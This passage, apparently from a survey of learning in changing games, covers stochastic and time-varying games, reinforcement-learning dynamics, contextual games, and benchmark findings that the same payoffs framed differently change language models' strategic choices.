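When the game can change, the defector earns 2, then 0, and then only 0.2, because the players resume cooperation in the poorer game. In general, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in the changing game if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, where b₁ and b₂ are the two benefits and c is the cost. In a single repeated game, the condition is b ≥ 2c. Since b₁ is larger than b₂, cooperation is easier to sustain in the changing game.

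As in the Weitz model, a changing environment can't sustain cooperation by itself if players meet only once and defection always yields a higher payoff. The direction of change matters too. With two states, the number of cooperators in the last round can determine the next game in eight ways. Six of these led players to spend more time in game 1, but cooperation evolved under only two of them. In both, mutual cooperation led to game 1 and mutual defection to game 2. After a single defection, win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in the next round and earn nothing in either game, so it mattered little which game followed.

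In another experiment, groups of four contributed to a public good. If everyone contributed, the group's next contributions were multiplied by 1.6. The multiplier after a defection depended on the version of the game. When a single defection immediately reduced it to its lowest value, 90% of choices were cooperative in the long run. That share was 77% when the multiplier fell gradually with each extra defector and 68% when it fell only after most of the group had defected. Groups cooperated least, at 15%, when the multiplier always stayed at 1.6.

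Fast deterioration can still lower payoffs if players make mistakes. In a version where a defection might end all profitable interaction, raising the probability of this increased cooperation but also made accidental defections more likely to end the game. Average payoffs were therefore highest when the probability was small but positive.

### A lower threshold in networks

In large groups, cooperators can also benefit from having cooperative neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) models a network in which each player has k neighbours. Each player always cooperates or always defects, so nobody reciprocates. At each step a random player dies, and that player's neighbours compete to fill the vacancy with their offspring, with a small advantage for those who earned more.

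If the game never changes, selection favours cooperation in this model when b/c > k, where b is the benefit of cooperating, c is its cost and k is the average number of contacts each individual has. Here, "favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. The condition b/c > k is hard to meet in a well-connected group. In a French high school where students had 36 contacts on average, the benefit of cooperating would have to be more than 36 times its cost.

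Su and colleagues then let each pair of neighbours move between two games, with the better one available only after mutual cooperation. The condition became

b₁/c > k − k′, where k′ = (k − 1)(b₁ − b₂)/(2c).

If each agent has 100 neighbours, the cost is 1 and the benefits differ by only 1, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5. With 36 neighbours per agent, it would fall from 36 to 18.5.

Here the game that follows a single defection is crucial, unlike in the model of Hilbe and colleagues. Cooperation spreads or shrinks where cooperators and defectors are neighbours, and when the game changes, a defector gets b₂ instead of b₁ from a cooperating neighbour. If mutual cooperation led to the poorer game and a single defection to the better one, the threshold would rise to 150.5. The game that follows mutual defection has almost no effect, because two defectors earn nothing in either game.

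The rule also depends on how strategies spread. If successful players reproduce first and then replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation in a single fixed game. When the game can change, selection favours cooperation if b₁ − b₂ > 2c, however many neighbours each player has. All these formulas assume that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction. They give the direction of selection but don't predict how many players will cooperate at any given time.

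### Knowing the state can help or hurt

So far, players whose strategies depend on the state have known which state they are in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares players who know the current state with players who only remember the last round's actions. With two states, the informed players have 256 deterministic strategies and the uninformed players have 16.

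In the first example, the benefit of cooperating is 1.8 in the good state and 1.3 in the bad state, and the cost is 1. Any defection in the good state leads to one round in the bad state, after which the players always return to the good state. Informed populations learned to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defected.

The difference comes from how long players can punish a defector. Uninformed players can use win-stay, lose-shift, but a player who defects once against it earns 1.8 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.6 over three rounds, compared with 2.4 from cooperating. Informed players can delay forgiveness until they are next in the bad state. A defector then earns 1.8 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.1 over four rounds, compared with 3.2 from cooperating.

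In the second example, players leave the bad state only if at least one of them cooperates there. Win-stay, lose-shift now resumes cooperation while the pair is still in the bad state, so defecting once earns 1.8 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.1 instead of 2.4. Uninformed players sustained cooperation very well, while informed players cooperated most of the time but somewhat less. The informed players drifted towards similar strategies that used information about the state and did almost equally well, and some of these were vulnerable to defectors.

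To see which example was more typical, Kleshnina and colleagues analysed all 64 games in which the current state and the players' actions completely determine the next state. When payoffs influenced imitation very weakly, information helped in 16 games, hurt in 16 and made no difference in 32. When the influence was stronger, information usually helped. Only two of the games gave uninformed players a sizeable advantage under some parameter values. In a survey of 46,656 games with random transitions, information again helped in most.

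In a game with random transitions between states, not knowing the current state can increase cooperation only slightly. In one example, any defection leads to the bad state, and players who cooperate there return to the good state with probability q. In the limit where payoffs barely affect imitation, knowing the state changes the cooperation rate by −3q(1 − q)/[64(1 + q)]. The reduction is largest at q ≈ 0.41, where it is only 0.8 percentage points. When payoffs affected imitation more strongly, uninformed players still cooperated more if q was small, but informed players tended to cooperate more if q was larger.

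### How reinforcement learners estimate the future

Players in these evolutionary models copy strategies that have already earned more, whereas a reinforcement learner improves its own strategy by trial and error. To plan ahead, it must estimate how each action will affect later payoffs, often using temporal-difference learning.

The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total it will earn if it takes action a in state s. After receiving a payoff u and reaching state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a new figure:

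Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[u + δV(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here η is the step size and V(s′) is the learner's estimate of the next state's value. In the two-state example with δ = 0.9, suppose the learner values defection in the good state at 16. It defects, earns 3 and moves to the bad state, which it values at 9.5. The new figure is 3 + 0.9 × 9.5, or about 11.5, so with η = 0.1 its estimate falls from 16 to about 15.6. If it had stayed in the good state, the new figure would have been 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and the estimate would have risen to 16.5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the new figure averages 16.3, the value calculated earlier.

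Individual updates are noisy because they depend on chance and on the other player's actions. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, removed this noise by supposing that agents interact many times before changing their behaviour. Each agent averages its errors over this batch of interactions, and the average approaches its expected value as the batch grows without limit. The equations then depend on the agents' current strategies and not on their estimates. In each state, the probability xₐ of action a follows multiplicative weights with step size ηβ, but with the action's expected error Eₐ in place of its payoff. As before, β is sensitivity to payoffs. For an actor–critic learner, which stores its strategy (the actor) separately from its estimates of value (the critic), this substitution makes no difference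 in a game with one state and no concern for the future.

Other temporal-difference methods give different equations. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes. In both, Eₐ contains the extra term −(1/β) ln xₐ, which counteracts very small probabilities and so maintains some exploration. Barfuss and colleagues compared the methods in a version of Matching Pennies in which one player can cause the two to swap roles. At a low step size, Q-learning and SARSA settled on choosing each action half the time, while the behaviour of actor–critic learners appeared chaotic. At a high step size and with little weight on the future, Q-learning and SARSA also began to cycle. These results are for exact averages, and Barfuss and colleagues left the comparison with noisy learners for later work.

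### From cycles to chaos as the future counts for more

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives continuous equations for actor–critic learners. It assumes that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so its value estimates are always accurate for the current strategies. In the simulations, the critic's step size was 100,000 times the actor's.

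With two actions, a player's strategy in each state is a single probability x, and its log odds are z = ln[x/(1 − x)]. The equation for each player and state is

z′ = Q₁ − Q₂ − τz.

Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the two actions, and τ is the strength of exploration. When τ is zero, this is replicator dynamics with long-run values in place of immediate payoffs.

Geng and colleagues proved a conservation law for the case without exploration. Imagine a cloud of possible starting strategies on a graph of every player's log odds in every state. Learning can stretch or bend the cloud, but its total volume stays the same if each part of the space has the weight det(I − δT), where T is the matrix of transition probabilities under the current strategies. For two states, this weight is

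(1 − δ)[1 − δ + δ(a + b)],

where a and b are the chances of leaving each state. At δ = 0 the weight is 1 everywhere. At δ = 0.95 it ranges from 0.0025, if the players never leave either state, to 0.0975, if they always do. A cloud can therefore never shrink to less than 1/39 of its original volume. If an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability attracted all nearby play, it would have to squeeze a cloud into an arbitrarily small space. So no such equilibrium can exist, and play with these learners can't settle on a mixed equilibrium for the same basic reason that it circles in ordinary Matching Pennies. The law doesn't prevent play from approaching pure strategies, because these are infinitely far away on a scale of log odds.

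Geng and colleagues also used a two-state version of Matching Pennies. Player 1 wins in state A if the players' choices match and in state B if they differ. The state changes whenever player 1 chooses heads.

At δ = 0 the players ignore the effect of their actions on the next state, so each state has its own closed cycles. At δ = 0.5 player 1 also considers which state playing heads will lead to. The cycles in the two states become linked and the paths more complicated, but the simulated learners stay close to the equations. At δ = 0.95 the simulations follow the equations at first and then depart from them. Paths calculated from starting probabilities only 0.001 apart also separate over time. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby paths separate in the long run, is close to zero over much of the range of δ but becomes positive at high values, which indicates chaos.

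A high discount factor made cooperation possible in the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game it makes learning impossible to predict far ahead. When players care about the future, what they do in one state affects what they learn in another, and the result depends on the game.

### Exploration as a stabiliser

The term −τz pulls the log odds back towards zero, so an action's past advantage fades in proportion to exp(−τt). At τ = 0.1, about 37% of it remains after 10 units of time. A player keeps a strong preference only while the preferred action still has a higher value. The term has much the same effect as the memory loss in Galla and Farmer's model.

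With exploration, the volume of the cloud can shrink. Near an equilibrium, exploration lowers the growth rate of every small disturbance by exactly τ, so the equilibrium attracts nearby play if τ exceeds the fastest growth rate that the values alone would produce. In the two-state Matching Pennies, τ = 0.1 made the Lyapunov exponent negative at every discount factor tested. At δ = 0.95, all ten randomly chosen starting points led to equal probabilities of heads and tails.

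In their second game, Geng and colleagues found that exploration could also change which equilibrium the players reached. In the good state, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator loses 1, and mutual defection pays nothing. Any defection leads to a bad state, which pays nothing and ends with probability 0.05 at each step. Cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.2, according to the earlier calculation adapted to these numbers. A δ of 0.9 is well above this threshold, but without exploration mutual defection is also an attractor at that value.

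If both players cooperate with probability x in the good state, the equations at δ = 0.9 are at rest when

τ ln[x/(1 − x)] = −1 + 3.6x²/(1.045 − 0.9x²).

The right-hand side is the long-run advantage of cooperating, which is close to −1 when cooperation is rare and almost 24 when everyone cooperates. Solving the equation for the four exploration levels that Geng and colleagues illustrate gives these stable outcomes.

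| Exploration τ | Probability of cooperating at a stable equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13%, or nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52%, or nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

When the exploration parameter τ is 0.5, players who start out defecting keep doing so most of the time. As exploration increases, they try cooperation more often, spend longer in the good state and find cooperation more valuable. The defecting equilibrium disappears when τ reaches about 0.9. Geng and colleagues found that at 1.5, every starting point that used both actions led to cooperation. Above about 1.95, an alternative to full cooperation appears again, because exploration now also weakens preferences for cooperating. At 5.5, the players choose almost at random.

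The useful range of τ is therefore limited and depends on the payoffs. If every payoff doubled, τ would have to double to have the same effect, so a designer who didn't know the payoffs could easily set τ too low or too high. The analysis also assumes that both players have the same τ, which a company that controls only one player can't ensure. Geng and colleagues add that random variation in single actions may not help if cooperation requires a coordinated series of steps. For example, a language model that chooses its words more randomly won't necessarily try a different plan.

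Reinforcement learning doesn't favour cooperation in every stochastic game. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (Huang, Cao and Wang, 2020) simulates groups of three or more players and compares actor–critic learning with two decision rules that do not learn. Learning increased cooperation when the temptation to defect was weak but reduced it when the temptation was strong. The players learned a single shared policy, so the result may not apply to agents that learn separately.

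### Is a stochastic game only a larger fixed game?

One could object that a stochastic game is still a fixed game, because its set of states, the payoffs in each state and the transition probabilities all stay the same. An analyst could reduce it to an ordinary payoff matrix by treating each complete plan as a single action and using expected discounted totals as the payoffs.

This is formally correct. In the two-state example with δ = 0.9, each player plans either to cooperate or to defect whenever the pair is in the good state. Starting from the good state, the payoffs are as follows.

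| | Column's plan is to cooperate | Column's plan is to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's plan is to cooperate** | 20, 20 | 0, 8.9 |
| **Row's plan is to defect** | 8.9, 0 | 3.0, 3.0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a coordination game with two strict equilibria. This conversion soon becomes impractical in larger games, since a player with two actions in each of 20 states has more than a million deterministic plans. The general problem is also hard when we work with the states directly. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it exactly as hard as finding an equilibrium of an ordinary one-shot game.

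The matrix correctly shows the two pure equilibria but not which one learners will reach. Suppose first that a large population follows replicator dynamics and each member keeps to one of the two plans for a whole game. Cooperators earn more if their share x satisfies 20x > 8.9x + 3.0(1 − x), so cooperation spreads if more than about 21% of the population start with the cooperative plan.

Now suppose that only two agents are learning, and that each cooperates with the same probability x every time they are in the good state. They use the actor–critic equations without exploration. Cooperating costs each of them 1 immediately but increases the chance of staying in the good state by 0.5x. Its long-run advantage is therefore

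−1 + 0.5δx(V − W), where V − W = (1 + x)/[1 − 0.9δ + 0.5δ(1 − x²)].

This is positive only if x² + x/2 > 1/δ − 0.4. At δ = 0.9, the two agents need to start with a probability of cooperating above about 63%, and even if δ is almost 1, they need about 56%.

The threshold is higher for the pair because each agent cooperates only some of the time. Two committed cooperators stay in the good state forever, but two agents who each cooperate 40% of the time soon leave it. If cooperation starts at 40%, the population therefore ends up cooperating and the pair ends up defecting, even though the payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor are the same.

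## Payoffs that change with time or observed circumstances

Many payoffs change for reasons that players barely influence, unlike in a stochastic game, where players' actions help determine which payoffs they face next. For example, rain slows a commuter's route and demand for toys rises before Christmas, regardless of what commuters or toy shops did earlier. Players have to adapt to such changes as they happen or learn to recognise the circumstances in which they occur.

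### When the best action keeps changing

Suppose action A has a payoff of 1 in odd-numbered rounds and 0 in even-numbered ones, while action B has the reverse. Over 100 rounds, always choosing either action yields 50. An agent that always chooses A therefore has zero regret, since no single action would have earned more, but it misses half of the available payoff.

Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best action in each round:

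D(T) = Σₜ [maxₐ uₜ(a) − uₜ(aₜ)].

The notation is the same as for ordinary regret, with aₜ as the agent's actual choice. Always choosing A gives a dynamic regret of 50. Multiplicative weights does worse because it responds to each change in payoffs one round late. With a step size of 0.5, it chooses the better action with probability 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.38 in even ones, so its expected total payoff is about 44.

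No learning rule can guarantee low dynamic regret if payoffs can change in any way. Suppose a fair coin decides before each round which of two actions pays 1 and which pays 0. An agent that can't see the coin earns 50 on average over 100 rounds, however it learns, while choosing the best action in every round would earn 100. Useful guarantees therefore need some limit on how the payoffs change.

### Tracking an equilibrium that moves

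*Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) examines when several learners can stay close to the current equilibrium of a changing game. The players don't know the rules or see one another's actions. Each receives only a noisy estimate of how its payoff would change if it adjusted its own action slightly, and responds using mirror descent, a family of learning rules that includes gradient ascent and multiplicative weights.

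For example, two firms might choose quantities q₁ and q₂ and sell at the price a − q₁ − q₂, where a is the level of demand. If they have no costs, firm 1's profit rises with its own output at the rate a − 2q₁ − q₂, and each firm sells a/3 in equilibrium. If both start with the same output q and use gradient ascent with step size γ, q changes by γ(a − 3q) each round.

Now let demand rise by d every round, so that the equilibrium rises by d/3. The firms' distance e below it becomes

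(1 − 3γ)e + d/3

in the next round, and settles at d/(9γ) if the step size is small enough for learning to be stable. With d = 0.009, the firms lag by 0.01 if γ = 0.1 and by 0.1 if γ = 0.01. A larger step keeps them closer, but it also passes on more of the error in each noisy estimate.

The firms can follow the equilibrium because the game always pulls them towards it. The formal condition is strong monotonicity. If v(x) lists the rate at which each player's payoff rises with its own action, then some positive α must satisfy

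[v(x′) − v(x)] · (x′ − x) ≤ −α‖x′ − x‖²

for every two combinations of actions x and x′. In the example, if the firms' outputs differ by d₁ and d₂ between the two combinations, the left-hand side is −[d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)²], so the condition holds with α = 1. A strongly monotone game has exactly one equilibrium.

For a sequence of such games, Duvocelle and colleagues measure change by the total distance the equilibrium travels:

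drift(T) = Σₜ ‖x*ₜ₊₁ − x*ₜ‖,

where x*ₜ is the equilibrium in round t. If drift(T)/T goes to zero, suitable step sizes make the average squared distance between play and equilibrium go to zero as well. This can be slow. If drift grows like the square root of T, the guaranteed average error falls only like T^(−1/6), so it takes a million times as many rounds to cut it to a tenth.

If the games converge to a fixed game, play converges to the equilibrium of that game. This requires only strict monotonicity, a weaker condition in which the left-hand side above is negative whenever x and x′ differ. A step size of 1/t then works even if the payoffs converge quite slowly, and the players don't need to know how slowly. But 1/t is a poor choice if the game keeps changing, because the players' steps eventually become too small to keep up. The best step size therefore depends on how the game will change,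 which the players may not know.

### Three ways to judge play in a changing zero-sum game

Matching Pennies is not strongly monotone, because the left-hand side of the condition is always zero. If a sequence of such zero-sum games converges to a fixed game, Duvocelle and colleagues can guarantee only that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium. If the sequence never converges, it is not obvious how to define good play.

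In 2019, Adrian Rivera Cardoso and others proposed adding up the payoff matrices of all the rounds and comparing the players' total payoff with the equilibrium payoff of the summed game. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that this measure can give an error even when both players play perfectly. Suppose Row and Column play Matching Pennies for 50 rounds. In the next 50, Row wins 1 by choosing heads and loses 1 by choosing tails, whatever Column does. If both play the equilibrium of each round, Row earns 0 in the first half and 50 in the second. In the summed game, however, Column can hold Row to 0 by always choosing tails. The measure therefore gives an error of 50, although neither player could have improved in any round.

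Zhang and colleagues use three other measures. The right-hand column of the table shows them applied to 100 rounds of ordinary Matching Pennies in which Row always chooses heads and Column alternates between heads and tails.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual regret | A player's total payoff with that of its best fixed action | Row 0, Column 100 |
| Dynamic Nash equilibrium regret | The total payoff with the sum of each round's equilibrium payoff | 0 |
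| Duality gap | The players' actual payoffs with those from best responses in every round | 200 |

The duality gap, the sum of the two players' dynamic regrets, is the most demanding of the three measures. Dynamic Nash equilibrium regret is zero here only because Row's wins and losses cancel out, even though Column could have won every round.

How well the players can do depends on how much the game changes. Zhang and colleagues measure that change by P, the total movement of the equilibrium strategies; V, the sum of the squared changes in the payoff matrix from one round to the next; and W, the matrix's total distance from its average. Squaring makes gradual change count for little in V. Ten thousand changes of 0.01 and a hundred changes of 1 both total 100, but V is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

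Their algorithm avoids having to guess the right learning rate. Each player runs several copies of a learning rule with different step sizes, and a second rule shifts weight towards the copies that perform well and change their strategies less abruptly. If both players use it, individual regret grows no faster than

√(1 + V + min(P, W)),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The duality gap per round goes to zero if V + min(P, W) grows more slowly than T, and dynamic Nash equilibrium regret per round does so if either P or W does. Even if the opponent does something else and the matrix changes wildly, a player's individual regret grows no faster than about √T.

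### Convergence in almost every round

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, studied a simpler method, optimistic gradient ascent with a constant step size. If gₜ is the most that either player could gain by switching alone in round t, they proved that in zero-sum games

Σₜ gₜ² ≤ C(1 + E + V),

where C is a constant and E measures the movement of approximate equilibria. If E and V both grow more slowly than T, the share of rounds in which a player could gain more than any given amount goes to zero. This is a statement about actual play, not just its average.

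Approximate equilibria are useful because exact equilibria can change sharply when payoffs barely change. Suppose that, whatever the opponent does, one action yields 0 and the other alternates between 0.001 and −0.001. The exact equilibrium changes every round, so P grows in proportion to T. But a player who always chooses the first action never forgoes more than 0.001 in a round. In E, the players can be compared with this constant strategy, with a small penalty because it is only an approximate equilibrium.

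The result doesn't extend to every game. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar bound for ordinary gradient ascent in potential games, using changes in the potential. General games are harder, even with a fixed payoff matrix. If all the players had low dynamic regret, their strategies in some round would be an approximate Nash equilibrium. So an efficient learning rule could guarantee low dynamic regret for all players in every game only if such equilibria were easy to find, which most computer scientists doubt. For these games, the researchers instead add a mediator that recommends actions to the players, and prove convergence to correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by departing from the mediator's recommendation.

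### When the game changes too fast

None of these tracking results gives a useful guarantee if the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose demand in the two-firm example alternates each round between 1.5 and 2.4. The equilibrium output then alternates between 0.5 and 0.8, but firms that learn in small steps stay near 0.65, which is too high in one round and too low in the next. Larger steps don't help, because they move each firm towards an output that will be out of date by the next round.

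Methods that rely on payoffs changing slowly can do worse than simpler ones. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses the latest payoffs to forecast the next ones. In the example with alternating actions, this forecast is wrong every time. With a step size of 0.5, the agent earns less than 33 over 100 rounds, compared with about 44 for the ordinary rule.

Fast change can be predictable, though. The alternating payoffs follow an obvious pattern, and a learner that treated odd and even rounds separately could earn nearly 100. An analyst can also make sense of rapid change if a known rule determines how play changes the payoffs.

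### Treating the environment as another player

*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) shows that a class of games whose payoffs respond to the players can be rewritten as larger fixed games. One example, taken from Tung Mai and others, is a population that plays rock-paper-scissors while using up the resources its strategies depend on.

Let yᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, and wᵢ the share of the environment that favours it. Strategy i earns the usual rock-paper-scissors payoff against strategy j, plus μ(wᵢ − wⱼ), where μ is positive. The environment turns against popular strategies:

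wᵢ′ = wᵢ(Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ − yᵢ).

This looks like a game with a changing payoff matrix. But the equation for w is itself a replicator equation, for a player that loses 1 whenever it matches the population's strategy. The extra payoff to strategy i, averaged over the population, is

μ Σⱼ (wᵢ − wⱼ)yⱼ = μ(wᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ),

which is what the population would earn, relative to its average, if it gained μ from each match with the environment. The whole system is therefore a fixed game in which the population plays rock-paper-scissors against itself and a matching game against the environment. If we multiply the environment's payoffs by μ, gains and losses in the matching game always cancel.

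The fixed game has a conserved quantity, much as Matching Pennies does. Under the equations above, the logarithm of y₁y₂y₃ changes at the rate μ(1 − 3Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ), and the logarithm of w₁w₂w₃ at the rate 3Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ − 1. So

y₁y₂y₃(w₁w₂w₃)^μ

never changes. No share can approach zero, because this product would then approach zero too. Since ln wᵢ stays within bounds, its average rate of change must go to zero, which means that every yᵢ has the same long-run average as Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ. The three shares add up to 1, so each averages one third. The same reasoning applied to y shows that each wᵢ also averages one third.

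Skoulakis and colleagues extend the reduction to networks of many populations and environments. They prove that, in the competitive systems they study, almost every path returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to its start. Although play never settles, average behaviour and average payoffs converge to the equilibrium values of the time-averaged game, and an efficient algorithm can calculate these averages in advance.

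The recurrence depends on the zero-sum structure. In the Weitz model, where the environment also responds to play, the cycles can grow or die out, depending on the payoffs. The reduction also requires the analyst to know how the environment responds, and analysts rarely know this for a market or a road network.

### Acting on a signal

Players who don't know what drives the payoffs may still see something useful before they act, as when a commuter checks the traffic report. *Contextual Games* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2021) models this situation. In each round, all the players observe a context z, choose their actions and receive payoffs that depend on both the context and the actions. A change of context therefore differs from a change of wording, which doesn't affect the payoffs.

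The natural standard is no longer the best fixed action but the best fixed rule π from contexts to actions. Player i's contextual regret is

Rᵢ(T) = max_π Σₜ uᵢ(π(zₜ), a₋ᵢ,ₜ, zₜ) − Σₜ uᵢ(aₜ, zₜ),

where aₜ is the joint action in round t and a₋ᵢ,ₜ is the part of it that the other players chose. If the context never changes, this is ordinary regret.

In the alternating example, let the context be whether the round is odd or even. The best rule earns 100, so an agent that always chooses A has a contextual regret of 50. An agent that runs multiplicative weights separately for each context, again with a step size of 0.5, earns about 97 in expectation. The payoffs still change every round, but this no longer prevents the agent from learning because they are constant within each context.

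The corresponding equilibrium is called a contextual coarse correlated equilibrium. It assigns a distribution over joint actions to each context, such that no player gains on average by committing in advance to its own rule for choosing an action in each context. Sessa and colleagues give the example of a map service that recommends a route to each driver according to the weather and traffic. At equilibrium, no driver could shorten their average journey by ignoring the service and following a personal rule such as "take the bridge unless it rains".

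Players can reach contextual coarse correlated equilibria without a map service. Suppose an observer records how often each joint action occurs in each context. If no player's contextual regret exceeds ε a round, no player could gain more than ε a round by departing from the recorded pattern. The recorded frequencies therefore approach the set of these equilibria as regret per round goes to zero.

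### Learning from similar situations

Learning separately for each context works only if contexts recur. With Z possible contexts over T rounds, the upper bound on regret grows like √(TZ), which is useless if there are as many contexts as rounds. Sessa and colleagues therefore assume that similar actions in similar circumstances have similar payoffs. They express this with a kernel, which scores how alike two combinations of actions and context are. After each round, a player sees what the others did and uses the kernel to estimate what its other actions would have earned. The algorithm deliberately overestimates payoffs where data are scarce, then uses the estimates in multiplicative weights.

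For large sets of contexts, one version of the algorithm also assumes that the best rule changes only gradually with the context. It groups nearby contexts and learns one strategy for each group. If c numbers describe each context, the algorithm's guaranteed regret over T rounds grows roughly like T^((c+1)/(c+2)). Halving the guaranteed regret per round takes 8 times as many rounds if c = 1, but about 4,000 times as many if c = 10.

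Another version uses all past experience to estimate payoffs in the current context. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of contexts, but it holds only if the contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the other players don't see the current one.

Sessa and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation of traffic in Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. Each of 528 agents had to send a set amount of traffic between two points and could choose among five routes. The context was the capacity of the roads, which came at random from ten profiles in which each road had between 0 and 120% of its normal capacity. If traffic x uses a road with capacity z, the travel time is

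f[1 + 0.15(x/z)⁴],

where f is the time on an empty road. Halving the capacity of a full road therefore almost triples the travel time, from 1.15f to 3.4f.

On average over five runs, agents that used the new algorithm had shorter travel times and caused less congestion than agents that always took the shortest route, that learned but ignored capacities, or that used an existing contextual method which did not exploit similarity. The version that used all past experience did best. But its theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this experiment, because the other agents could see the capacities too. The conditions were also favourable, since only ten profiles occurred and agents knew the exact capacity of every road they might use before setting out.

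A real traffic report is less complete, and the link between signal and payoff can change, such as when a new bridge opens. The contextual guarantees assume that this link stays fixed and that experience in one context helps predict payoffs in others. If every context were new and unlike any before it, the best rule could pick a different action each round, and contextual regret would equal dynamic regret. A player would then be no better off than the agent guessing the coin, unless the payoffs changed slowly.

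## Language models that play the same payoffs differently

A traffic report matters in a contextual game because it tells drivers something about the payoffs, but in standard theory a mere change of wording should make no difference. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, state this assumption formally. Suppose a new description f renames each action a as f(a). It describes the same game if

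uᵢᶠ(f(a₁), f(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

for each player i and every pair of actions. "Cooperate" can become "share" or "Option B" as long as all the payoffs stay the same.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, in which people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. With a language model, researchers can vary the story and the payoffs separately to see which affects its choices.

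### GT-HarmBench

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes stories based on six simple games. The researchers started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. The language model GPT-5.1 picked out 604 entries that involved strategic choices by several parties and matched each with every game that fitted it. For each of the 1,816 pairs, the model wrote the story from both players' points of view and assigned payoffs between −10 and 10. It then scored the stories for realism and for fit with the game, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. When two people classified 30 of the stories by game, they agreed on 26.

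In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Each side does best by accelerating alone, but both prefer mutual limits to an arms race, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

The other games have different incentives. In Chicken, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. In Stag Hunt, the best outcome requires both players to take a risk. In Coordination, the players only need to choose the same option. In Battle of the Sexes, they also need to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. In No Conflict, one action is best for both players whatever the other does.

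The 15 models were Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-4o; Gemini 3 Pro and Flash; Grok 4.1 Fast; Llama 3.3 70B and 3.2 3B; Qwen3 30B and 8B; and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model advised both players separately, and the main measure was how often its two answers together produced the highest total payoff. This is a demanding test because a model that cooperated 70% of the time, independently in each role, would achieve mutual cooperation only 49% of the time.

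| Game | Stories | Highest total payoff, story only | Change with payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | −47 points |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | +2 points |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | −11 points |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | +18 points |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | −23 points |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | −7 points |

With the stories alone, the models reached the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

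Cobben and colleagues then added the payoff numbers to the stories. Across 14 models, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, while choices that maximised total payoff fell by 10.6 points. The stories had already described how each player ranked the outcomes, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma adding the numbers created no new reason to defect. The effect varied widely between models. Choices that maximised total payoff fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and they rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

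Removing the story had a much larger effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the 14 models that Cobben and colleagues could still test were given only a payoff matrix and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", mutual cooperation fell from about 50% to 3% and mutual defection rose from 29% to 91%. Claude 4.5 Opus went from almost always cooperating to never cooperating.

A model can play the equilibrium without understanding the payoffs. Without the stories, Llama 3.2 3B defected in almost every Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also never found the best outcome in the No Conflict games. It probably favoured one label regardless of the payoffs. The order of the options affected larger models too. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in Coordination, with payoffs shown, success fell by 10.5 points on average, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

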